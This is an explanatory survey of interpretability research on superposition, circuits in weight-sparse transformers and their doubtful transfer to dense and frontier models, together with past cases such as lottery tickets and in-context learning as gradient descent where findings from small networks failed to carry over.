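Turner and colleagues rewrote the whole model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Nearly all the connections with the greatest effect were helpful. This is the compromise the toy model predicts, in which a network tolerates interference that does little harm. Weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to avoid such tangled connections from the start.

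The "utions" example is unusually good evidence because anyone can identify the tokens involved without a sparse autoencoder, and the effect on the loss was measured. But incomplete training may also have contributed to the harmful connections. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of them might have shrunk with more training. The measurements also require too much computation to apply throughout a frontier model.

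### Is "validated only in the toy setting" still right?

The Mechanistic Validity project grades interpretability findings using criteria from fields such as neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory. Its *Case Study* of superposition grades the theory "validated" in toy models but only "proposed to causally suggestive" in real ones. In toy networks, researchers can see every direction, predict how much interference an overlap will cause, and confirm the prediction by intervening. The evidence from real models is mostly indirect, according to the case study. Neurons may respond to several unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, and an autoencoder may find many features because its dictionary is large.

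The single grade for real models, "proposed", now covers claims with very different support. It is too low for the claim that language models give tokens overlapping directions. Some directions must overlap whenever the vocabulary is larger than the model's width, which is very probably the case in frontier models. Turner and colleagues have causal evidence that overlap creates harmful connections, but only from a tiny model. The scaling results extend to models with 70 billion parameters and fit the theory well, but they don't rule out competing explanations.

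The grade still seems right for the claim that matters most to interpretability, which is that the middle layers of a large model store far more abstract features than they have dimensions. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from sparse autoencoders, and the experiments with random networks and random directions show that this evidence is weak. The theory no longer predicts the regular shapes at this scale.

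*Case Study* suggests strengthening one feature in a real model by increasing amounts and recording how much the readings of other features change. If superposition works in the real model as it does in the toy network, those changes should be proportional to the overlaps between the features' directions.

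## Do the circuits of weight-sparse transformers exist in dense models?

Superposition makes the connections in a dense model hard to read, but a weight-sparse transformer has so few connections that researchers can sometimes trace every one that matters to a task. In such models, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found circuits small enough to draw on a whiteboard. They hope much larger dense models contain similar circuits, but have so far tested this only on small dense models.

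### Training with almost no connections

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

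A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few channels (individual numbers in the vectors) of the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. In a network of fixed size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but text prediction worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

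One component that stayed dense is a table of about 4.2 million entries, one for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the scores for the next token according to the current one. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

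1. **Add switches.** Every node gets a switch. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel.
2. **Freeze what is off.** A node that is switched off keeps its average activity over the training text, whatever the input.
3. **Train the switches.** The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser looks for a setting that does the task well with few nodes switched on.
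4. **Stop at a target.** The circuit is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15 nats. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, on a geometric average.

Researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the dense model's circuits had roughly 16 times as many edges, meaning nonzero weights between the nodes that remained after pruning. The pruning method removes nodes but not individual edges, so nearly every possible connection between a dense model's remaining nodes counts, even if it contributes almost nothing. The dense circuits might therefore shrink if researchers also pruned edges.

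### How the sparse model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must end with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. **Recognise the opening quote.** Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to it. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a quote is there. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
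2. **Look back and copy.** A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to attend and the type as the information to copy. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening quote and copies the type forward.
3. **Choose the closing quote.** A positive value raises the score of the double quote, and a negative value raises the score of the single quote.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could find a circuit this isolated by reading the weights, without starting from a task. Their other circuits are more entangled. For example, the main part of a circuit that counts brackets uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model.

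### Four claims between the circuit and a frontier model

To conclude that a frontier model closes strings this way, we would need to accept four claims:

1. The pruned circuit can do the task.
2. The full sparse model does the task in the same way.
3. A dense model of similar ability does too.
4. So does a frontier model.

The pruned circuits can almost certainly do their tasks. They work with every other node frozen, and removing them from the full model severely damages its performance. But the tasks are easy, and the method helps the circuits somewhat. After pruning, Gao and colleagues adjust the scale and offset of the output scores to improve the loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified. They also run the pruning procedure 256 times for each model and task to find good settings. A search this thorough could find a set of nodes that does the task differently from the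 full model.

### Does the full sparse model use the circuit?

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but several did not match what the full models did.

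The most worrying result came from a nonsense task. In the sensible version, the model reads a clause about someone with a male or female name and continues with "he" or "she". The nonsense version replaced "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". A model has no reason to learn this rule from ordinary stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Evidently, a small, accurate circuit can be a product of the pruning. The sensible task took only about 10 nodes, though, so it was easier to find a circuit for something the model really does.

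Pruning also changed how parts of the network worked. In one full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and produced the right answer only because the nodes it copied from responded almost exclusively to names. One node responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterwards. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit.

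Some circuits also generalised differently from the full model. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. The researcher pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched, as they would if they relied on the second name.

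The normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, may cause part of the problem. When most nodes are removed, the remaining activity is weaker, so the last of these layers amplifies it more. A contribution that was minor in the full model can then determine the answer. Fixing the scales at their original values made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

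The replication's author set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. The author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though the pronoun circuits would then have needed about 100 nodes. The author concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a more faithful method.

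Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from randomly chosen text, and swaps those it treats as equivalent. But they also checked parts of their hand-studied circuits in the full model. According to their account of string closing, for example, the attention head's query (the signal that helps determine which tokens it attends to) is the same everywhere. Holding it constant throughout the training text did less than a fifth as much damage as setting it to zero. The string-closing circuit therefore has better support than a circuit found by pruning alone.

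Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, give another reason to check each circuit separately. They trained a weight-sparse model for comparison and found circuits in it. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it. Only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, so this is weak evidence about models in which 99.9% are zero.

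One proposed remedy is to remove only some of the nodes outside the circuit at a time. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the score of the right answer, while two nodes outside it add 3 and −3. Removing both leaves the score at 2, so the circuit seems to account for everything. Removing only one changes the score to −1 or 5, which shows that the nodes matter. Researchers who break models' weights into simpler components have met the same problem, and they now test their explanations by removing random subsets of nodes, or subsets that an adversary has chosen to make the explanation fail. The adversary has to use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could make even a correct explanation fail by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

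### What single weights do

Another way to avoid the problem is to study the weights without pruning the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to predict those places, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

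To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function predicted it mattered. This had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The function also had to apply to at most half of the text. For each weight, they chose the best of 100 candidate functions and retested it on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
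|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is evidence that sparse training gives some weights a stable role in the full network, which pruning cannot have created. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not pass. Some of them may have roles that the functions could not express because they could use only nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, a function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. The functions also predict only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

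The dense models' low scores suggest that hardly any of their weights have a single, describable role. If so, the nine edges of the string-closing circuit are unlikely to reappear as nine particular weights in a dense model. A dense model could still use the same algorithm but spread each step over many weights, as it would with superposition.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network directly. They took a dense model with four layers and trained a sparse one alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones and a decoder that turns them back. Training had four goals:

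- The sparse model should predict text well.
- The bridges should translate accurately in both directions.
- If a computation starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge into the sparse one, its output should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true of a computation that starts in the sparse model and crosses into the dense one.

A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose whether the sparse or dense network performs each step. Training covered only the combinations that switch between networks once. If the translation worked perfectly, each sparse layer would have the same overall effect as the matching dense layer. This would be a much stronger result than matching final outputs, but the two layers could still produce that effect differently.

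The bridged sparse model closed strings with a circuit much like the one described above. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that had opened with a double quote. They worked out how the sparse model's channel for quote type would differ if the quote were single, used a bridge to translate this difference into the dense model's activations, and added it to them. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply.

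In another experiment, they used a second sparse model bridged to the same dense one. The dense model had to choose between a colon, which follows "while True", and a new line, which follows "return True". One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative on lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while" and so end in a colon. Translating a change in this channel to the dense model made it more likely to write a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker than in the experiment with quotes.

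The experiments show that the dense model represents these properties and that its later layers use them. However, almost any method of closing a string must track the type of quote, so successful steering provides little evidence about whether the dense model uses a quote detector to find the opening quote. In the terms used for addition, the experiments show that the two models share a representation, but leave the algorithm and wiring largely untested. A researcher could probably have found a similar direction without a sparse model, by comparing the dense model's average activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings.

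Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model to match this particular dense model, so their result does not show that a sparse model trained on its own would learn the same circuits. The sparse model's resemblance to the independently trained string-closing circuit is encouraging, but it is one comparison on an easy task. Gao and colleagues called the work preliminary, and there appears to be no published follow-up that trains new bridges. The code released with the replication can train them, but its author reported no results.

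### A mistake predicted from the circuit

The circuit for counting brackets led to a more distinctive test. When a Python list contains other lists, it may need two closing brackets in a row instead of one. The sparse model decides between them in three steps:

1. Detect every opening bracket.
2. Average this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. Write two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold, and one if it is not.

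The weakness is that the model takes an average where it should keep a count. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.10, so the model correctly writes one closing bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.20, so it correctly writes two. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly writes one. (The real detector and threshold have other values.)

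Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the unpruned sparse model. The errors closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. The researchers also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model write two closing brackets after a flat list, and it did. Because these mistakes occurred in the unpruned model, they are good evidence that it uses the circuit.

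They then tried long lists on dense models of similar ability, and these models made the same mistake. This is the best evidence so far that one of the sparse circuits has a counterpart in dense models. The test did not depend on training a sparse model to imitate the dense one, and few people would have thought to look for the mistake without the circuit.

Still, models can fail on long lists for many reasons. Attention often spreads over more tokens as a text gets longer, and long lists may have been rare in the training data. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that dense models average brackets in this way, and assume they would make the mistake 95% of the time if they do and 50% of the time if they don't. Seeing the mistake then raises the chance only to 66%. Finding an internal signal in the dense model that weakens as the list grows, then showing that strengthening it corrects the answer,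 would be much stronger evidence.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Other researchers have looked for small circuits in dense models without training a sparse one from scratch. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Earlier studies had found larger circuits, partly because they looked at the MLP layers' outputs, which combine the contributions of many neurons. Looking at individual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance then made them about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

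They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. These groups matched those Anthropic researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model.

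These results make it more plausible that dense models contain fairly compact mechanisms, but the connections between a small number of neurons can still be very complicated. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to reach just over 80% of the full model's performance, while the string-closing circuit has nine edges. The tasks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the Llama circuit is far too large to draw by hand. It also comes from replacing all the other neurons with their averages, so it may have some of the same problems as the pruned circuits in the replication.

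Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse or Dense?* that language models generally use dense computation. The density varied with the input, and inputs that led to dense computation in one model tended to do so in others. Small circuits found on a few simple tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does most of the time.

A large circuit in a dense model may still implement a simple mechanism. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made a small language model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at once. They then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer, which it did fairly accurately. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined sparse neurons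 related to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

So a dense layer can carry out almost the same computation as a readable one and still be hard to interpret. Finding 16 times as many edges in a dense model doesn't show that it uses a different algorithm. But this dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, and a dense model trained only on text might learn a solution with no simple sparse equivalent.

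One way to look for a sparse equivalent of a dense model is to start from its weights. Yan and colleagues approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which adds intermediate units that each have few connections. They did this for single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from other replacement methods at the same accuracy. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. To do so, they had to retrain the remaining values to predict text, so the resulting model may compute some things differently from GPT-2.

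In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave existing models extra training that penalised connections between tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model kept only 0.44% of these connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models and tasks they studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. On a copying task in GPT-2, the attention heads that remained important behaved like induction heads, which fits what researchers have found in ordinary models.

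But extra training can replace the original mechanism instead of exposing it. Draye and colleagues illustrate their method with a small network that adds two-digit numbers. With ordinary training, the network spread information about each number across all the tokens, but it solved the same problem with a much simpler pattern when training penalized attention connections. A sparse network may therefore show a simpler way to do a task, and researchers still have to check whether the original network does it that way.

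### The distance to a frontier model

Nobody can close the remaining gap just by training a weight-sparse frontier model. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is because AI chips are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix-multiplication units and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues do not expect this kind of sparse model ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

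Gao and colleagues hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. These models might reveal circuit motifs, or recurring patterns of computation, that researchers could then look for in frontier models. They say their main aim is a fully interpretable model of that level, which they think could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

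One circuit found in a weight-sparse transformer gives some support to the idea that sparse and dense models share motifs. To track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string, the sparse model copies the variable's name to the place where its value is defined. When the name appears again, another attention head finds that place and copies the type of value. This closely resembles an induction head, so the motif probably occurs in frontier models too. But researchers already knew about the motif from dense models, so this is not yet an example of researchers learning something new about a larger model from a sparse one.

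A motif might also explain only a small part of what a frontier model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a GPT-3-level surrogate would be least informative about the abilities that distinguish frontier models from weaker ones. OpenAI also says its findings do not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

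Other forms of sparsity may require fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different widths and different limits on the number of active neurons. According to the curve they fitted, cutting the number of active neurons in a layer from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. All the models had five layers and were trained on short children's stories, so it would be risky to apply the figure to frontier models. The researchers also limited only the activity of MLP neurons, not the number of connections.

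The largest attempt to build interpretability into training uses a different approach. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on more than a trillion tokens. Just before the output, the model passes information through a layer of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, and a channel for whatever the concepts miss. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with scale.

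This is a serious counterexample to the view that interpretability always requires more resources as models grow. But the concept layer shows which concepts contribute to an output, not how the transformer before it computed them. That transformer is not weight-sparse, so Steerling-8B does not help us decide whether circuits like the one for closing strings exist in larger models.

For an existing frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. The sparse model would not need to match the frontier model's other abilities, which could make the computation feasible. Researchers would also need to check whether a sparse model fitted to a narrow set of examples still matched the frontier model on others, since many of the pruned circuits in the replication failed on examples they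 had not been fitted to.

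## Where has transfer failed, and what went wrong?

Nobody has checked most of the circuits found in small or sparse networks against a frontier model. But researchers have tested some other findings from small networks on larger ones, and several did not hold up. They failed for different reasons, and size explains less than one might expect.

### What has to carry over

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define external validity for experiments on small models. They use the term training recipe for everything a developer controls in training, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. An experimenter changes one part of a recipe *R* and measures an outcome. The effect of the change is

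effect(*R*) = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it.

A result from a small recipe is externally valid for a large recipe only if the effect is the same in both. Suppose adding mathematical text to the training data raises a small model's test score from 30 to 36 and a large model's from 70 to 71. The small experiment correctly measured a 6-point effect, but it is a poor guide to the large model, where the effect is 1 point.

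For some purposes, an effect can differ between small and large models as long as it changes with size in a known way. The best learning rate changes with size, but rules such as muP let developers convert it. Scaling laws let them estimate a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. König and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, whose researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation.

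Small models are cheap enough to train many times, so researchers can rule out chance, and they can change one thing at a time, so they know what caused the result. Neither advantage helps with external validity. Repeating the experiment described above a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of 6 points, but König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone cannot show that a result holds at a larger scale.

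The framework covers how changes in training affect any measurable property of a model, including the strength of a mechanism. For instance, when Şahin and colleagues suppressed the training signal for copying, far fewer strong induction heads formed. The corresponding claim is that the same change would have the same effect in a frontier model.

### Lottery tickets

Developers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. If they take the pruned network and train it again from a new random start, it usually does worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way round this for small image networks. They proposed that a large untrained network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy on its own, in no more training steps, as long as it keeps its original starting weights. They called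 this subnetwork a winning ticket and searched for it in four steps:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Permanently set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, and repeat from step 2.

Seven rounds of pruning, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, leave about 21% of the original weights. At that size, a network for recognising handwritten digits reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% of the weights, it performed as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the subnetworks new random starting weights, accuracy dropped below the full network's with 21% of the weights left. The subnetworks' success therefore depended on their starting weights as well as their connections.

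The method also worked on small colour images, but some deeper networks needed a lower learning rate or a warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually.

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried the lottery ticket experiment at a larger scale, using ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and a transformer that translated English into German. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights and could not reproduce the lottery ticket result on either network. They could still produce an accurate sparse network by pruning ResNet-50 gradually during a longer training run. This removed 80% of its weights and kept an accuracy of 76.52%, compared with 76.69% for the full network. The difficulty was in training a sparse network from the beginning, and they thought the likely cause was the complexity of the tasks and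 the size of the models.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* with a small change to the last step. They reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training, instead of from the start. Using values from 4.4% of the way through training, they could remove 70% of ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), the same team then looked for the condition that made the difference. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights, but showed them the images in different random orders and with different random distortions. They mixed the two sets of trained weights in various proportions. If the mixtures made hardly more errors than the two trained networks, the team called the original network stable, because the randomness of training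 no longer affected which region of solutions it reached.

| Network | Accuracy lost by resetting to the start (percentage points) | Was the sparse network stable at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 0.1 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, usual learning rate | 3.2 | No |
| ResNet-20, lower rate with warmup | 0.1 | Yes |
| VGG-16, usual learning rate | 2.8 | No |
| VGG-16, with warmup | 0.2 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | No |

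Size does not explain this pattern. ResNet-20 failed with 274,000 parameters, almost the same number as the digit network's 266,000, while VGG-16 succeeded with 14.7 million once it had a warmup. ResNet-50's sparse networks became stable about 5.5% of the way through training, roughly when they began to match the full network.

Stability is only part of the explanation. Randomly pruned versions of the digit network were nearly stable but still less accurate. When Frankle and colleagues removed even more weights from ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the sparse networks improved once they became stable but never matched the accuracy of the full ones. Stability is best read as a necessary condition for a ticket, and it happened to hold from the start in the first networks tested.

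Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge that the lottery ticket hypothesis broadly holds but has not produced a practical method. Finding a ticket normally means training the full network first, which defeats the purpose of saving computation. They quote Frankle himself saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still says the search takes a lot of computation. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) lists further variants that researchers devised because the original procedure failed in harder settings, including one that keeps the trained weights and resets only the learning-rate schedule.

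The lottery ticket hypothesis has changed more in its application to language models. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork of a pretrained model, and that training this subnetwork alone produces nearly the same final model. According to *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), a random subset of the weights is enough for this kind of training if it is large enough, so there is no single winning ticket to find. This may be because a pretrained model is long past the unstable early phase of training, but it is also a different claim from the original hypothesis, which was about untrained networks.

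### In-context learning as gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt by doing the equivalent of gradient descent as it reads them, while its own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the prompt contains *N* pairs of numbers (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) that follow a rule *y* = *wx*, and then a new *x*. The model has to predict the new *y*. Someone who starts with *w* = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error gets *w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, where *η* is the learning rate. The prediction is then

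(*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*).

An attention head can calculate this directly. It compares the new *x* with each earlier *x*ᵢ and adds up the *y*ᵢ, weighting each by the result. The only change from a normal transformer is that the head must skip the softmax, the step that turns these comparisons into positive shares that add up to one.

For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new *x* is 3 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first step gives *w* = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction is 3, but the right answer is 6. A second attention layer can take a second step, which raises *w* to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

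This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single attention layer of this kind on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten input numbers. It made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. Its weights matched the hand-built ones once the researchers allowed for equivalent ways of writing them, and mixing the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

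The evidence for these networks is about as strong as any in interpretability. But von Oswald and colleagues stated their hypothesis for sequence-prediction transformers in general, and suggested that induction heads might be a special case. They also expected their results for simplified attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some set of weights makes a transformer's in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on any well-defined task. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because those networks were trained only to infer a rule from a list of examples, whereas a language model is trained to predict ordinary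 text and picks up in-context learning along the way.

Shen and colleagues then compared the theory with real models:

- **Sparsity:** At the size of LLaMA-7B, two of the hand-built matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros. The real ones have far fewer weights near zero.
- **Change during training:** GPT-J's in-context learning on a news-classification task stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing. It therefore does not depend on one exact set of weights.
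- **Order:** Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. When the researchers put eight examples into ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied.
- **Outputs:** Across several datasets and numbers of examples, in-context learning and gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's predictions in different ways.

The first two comparisons are weaker than they look. von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of their matrices need to match the construction, so many different sets of weights, including dense ones, can do the same calculation. The test of order is much better because it concerns what the model does. It rules out exact equivalence to ordinary full-batch gradient descent, but not a similar process that gives some positions in the prompt more weight than others. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains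 an open hypothesis".

Larger models rely on function-vector heads for few-shot tasks, which makes the general claim even less likely, since a model that recognises a familiar task does not need to fit a new rule to the examples. It might still fit one for an unfamiliar task, such as an invented regression problem.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to classification and to attention with softmax, which von Oswald and colleagues left out. This removes one difference between the small networks and real ones, but better mathematics for the small networks cannot remove the bigger difference in what the networks were trained to do.

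### A simplified model that fits only familiar data

A simplified copy of a trained network can also mislead researchers about that network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. At each closing position, the model had to choose the type that matched the last unclosed bracket. The first layer appeared to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used this depth to attend to that bracket.

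To study the second layer, they simplified its queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They recorded these vectors on 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions along which they varied most, and discarded the rest. This is a common step in interpretability research. With only four directions left, the simplified model still matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time, as long as the test sequences had patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training.

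The original network handled new patterns almost perfectly, but the simplified one often failed on them. Anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the original had learned something narrower than it had.

A different simplification misled in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues left the vectors unchanged and made the head put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position. This version agreed with the original on new patterns. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time, the simplified version did slightly better. A researcher relying on it would have expected success in some cases where the original network fails, which is the worse error for safety.

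The first failure has a fairly clear cause. The method keeps the directions that vary most on the data used to fit it, but a direction that varies little on that data can be essential on other data. Suppose one direction only distinguishes nine levels of nesting from ten. If few training sequences go that deep, the direction accounts for very little of the variation, and the method discards it. The attention experiment is harder to explain this way, because its simplification used no data. That simplification replaced a blurred calculation with a cleaner one that makes fewer mistakes.

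The problem also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, and smaller where many local clues point to the same answer. This is a concern for circuit research, which has tended to study tasks with precise rules.

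Many of the pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers failed in the same way. Replacement models are also at risk, because researchers fit them to a particular set of texts. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues list this as an open problem, which they call proxy fidelity. In their example, a researcher finds no circuit for deception in a replacement model, but the target could still contain one. They suggest training replacement models to respond to interventions as the target does, and deriving a mathematical limit on how much the two models' internals can differ when their outputs agree to a given degree.

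### Small runs that choose the wrong data

Developers often choose the training text for a large model by testing candidate datasets on small models. They usually train one small model on each dataset, with identical settings to keep the comparison fair, and pick the dataset that gives the best result.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that identical settings can make the comparison less fair. König and colleagues cite their work as an example of conclusions about data that flip when other settings change. Different datasets have different best learning rates, so a single rate may suit one dataset and handicap another. With invented numbers, the problem looks like this:

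| | Loss on dataset A | Loss on dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one shared learning rate | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Small model, best learning rate for each dataset | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Dataset A does better at the shared rate. But a developer will tune the large run's settings to the winning dataset, and B is better after tuning. In the framework's terms, the experiment measured the effect of changing the data under a recipe that nobody intended to use at full size.

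As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a much lower learning rate than usual. They report that the resulting rankings agree well with those of larger, tuned models. In the lottery ticket case, too, a gentler learning rate made the difference between success and failure.

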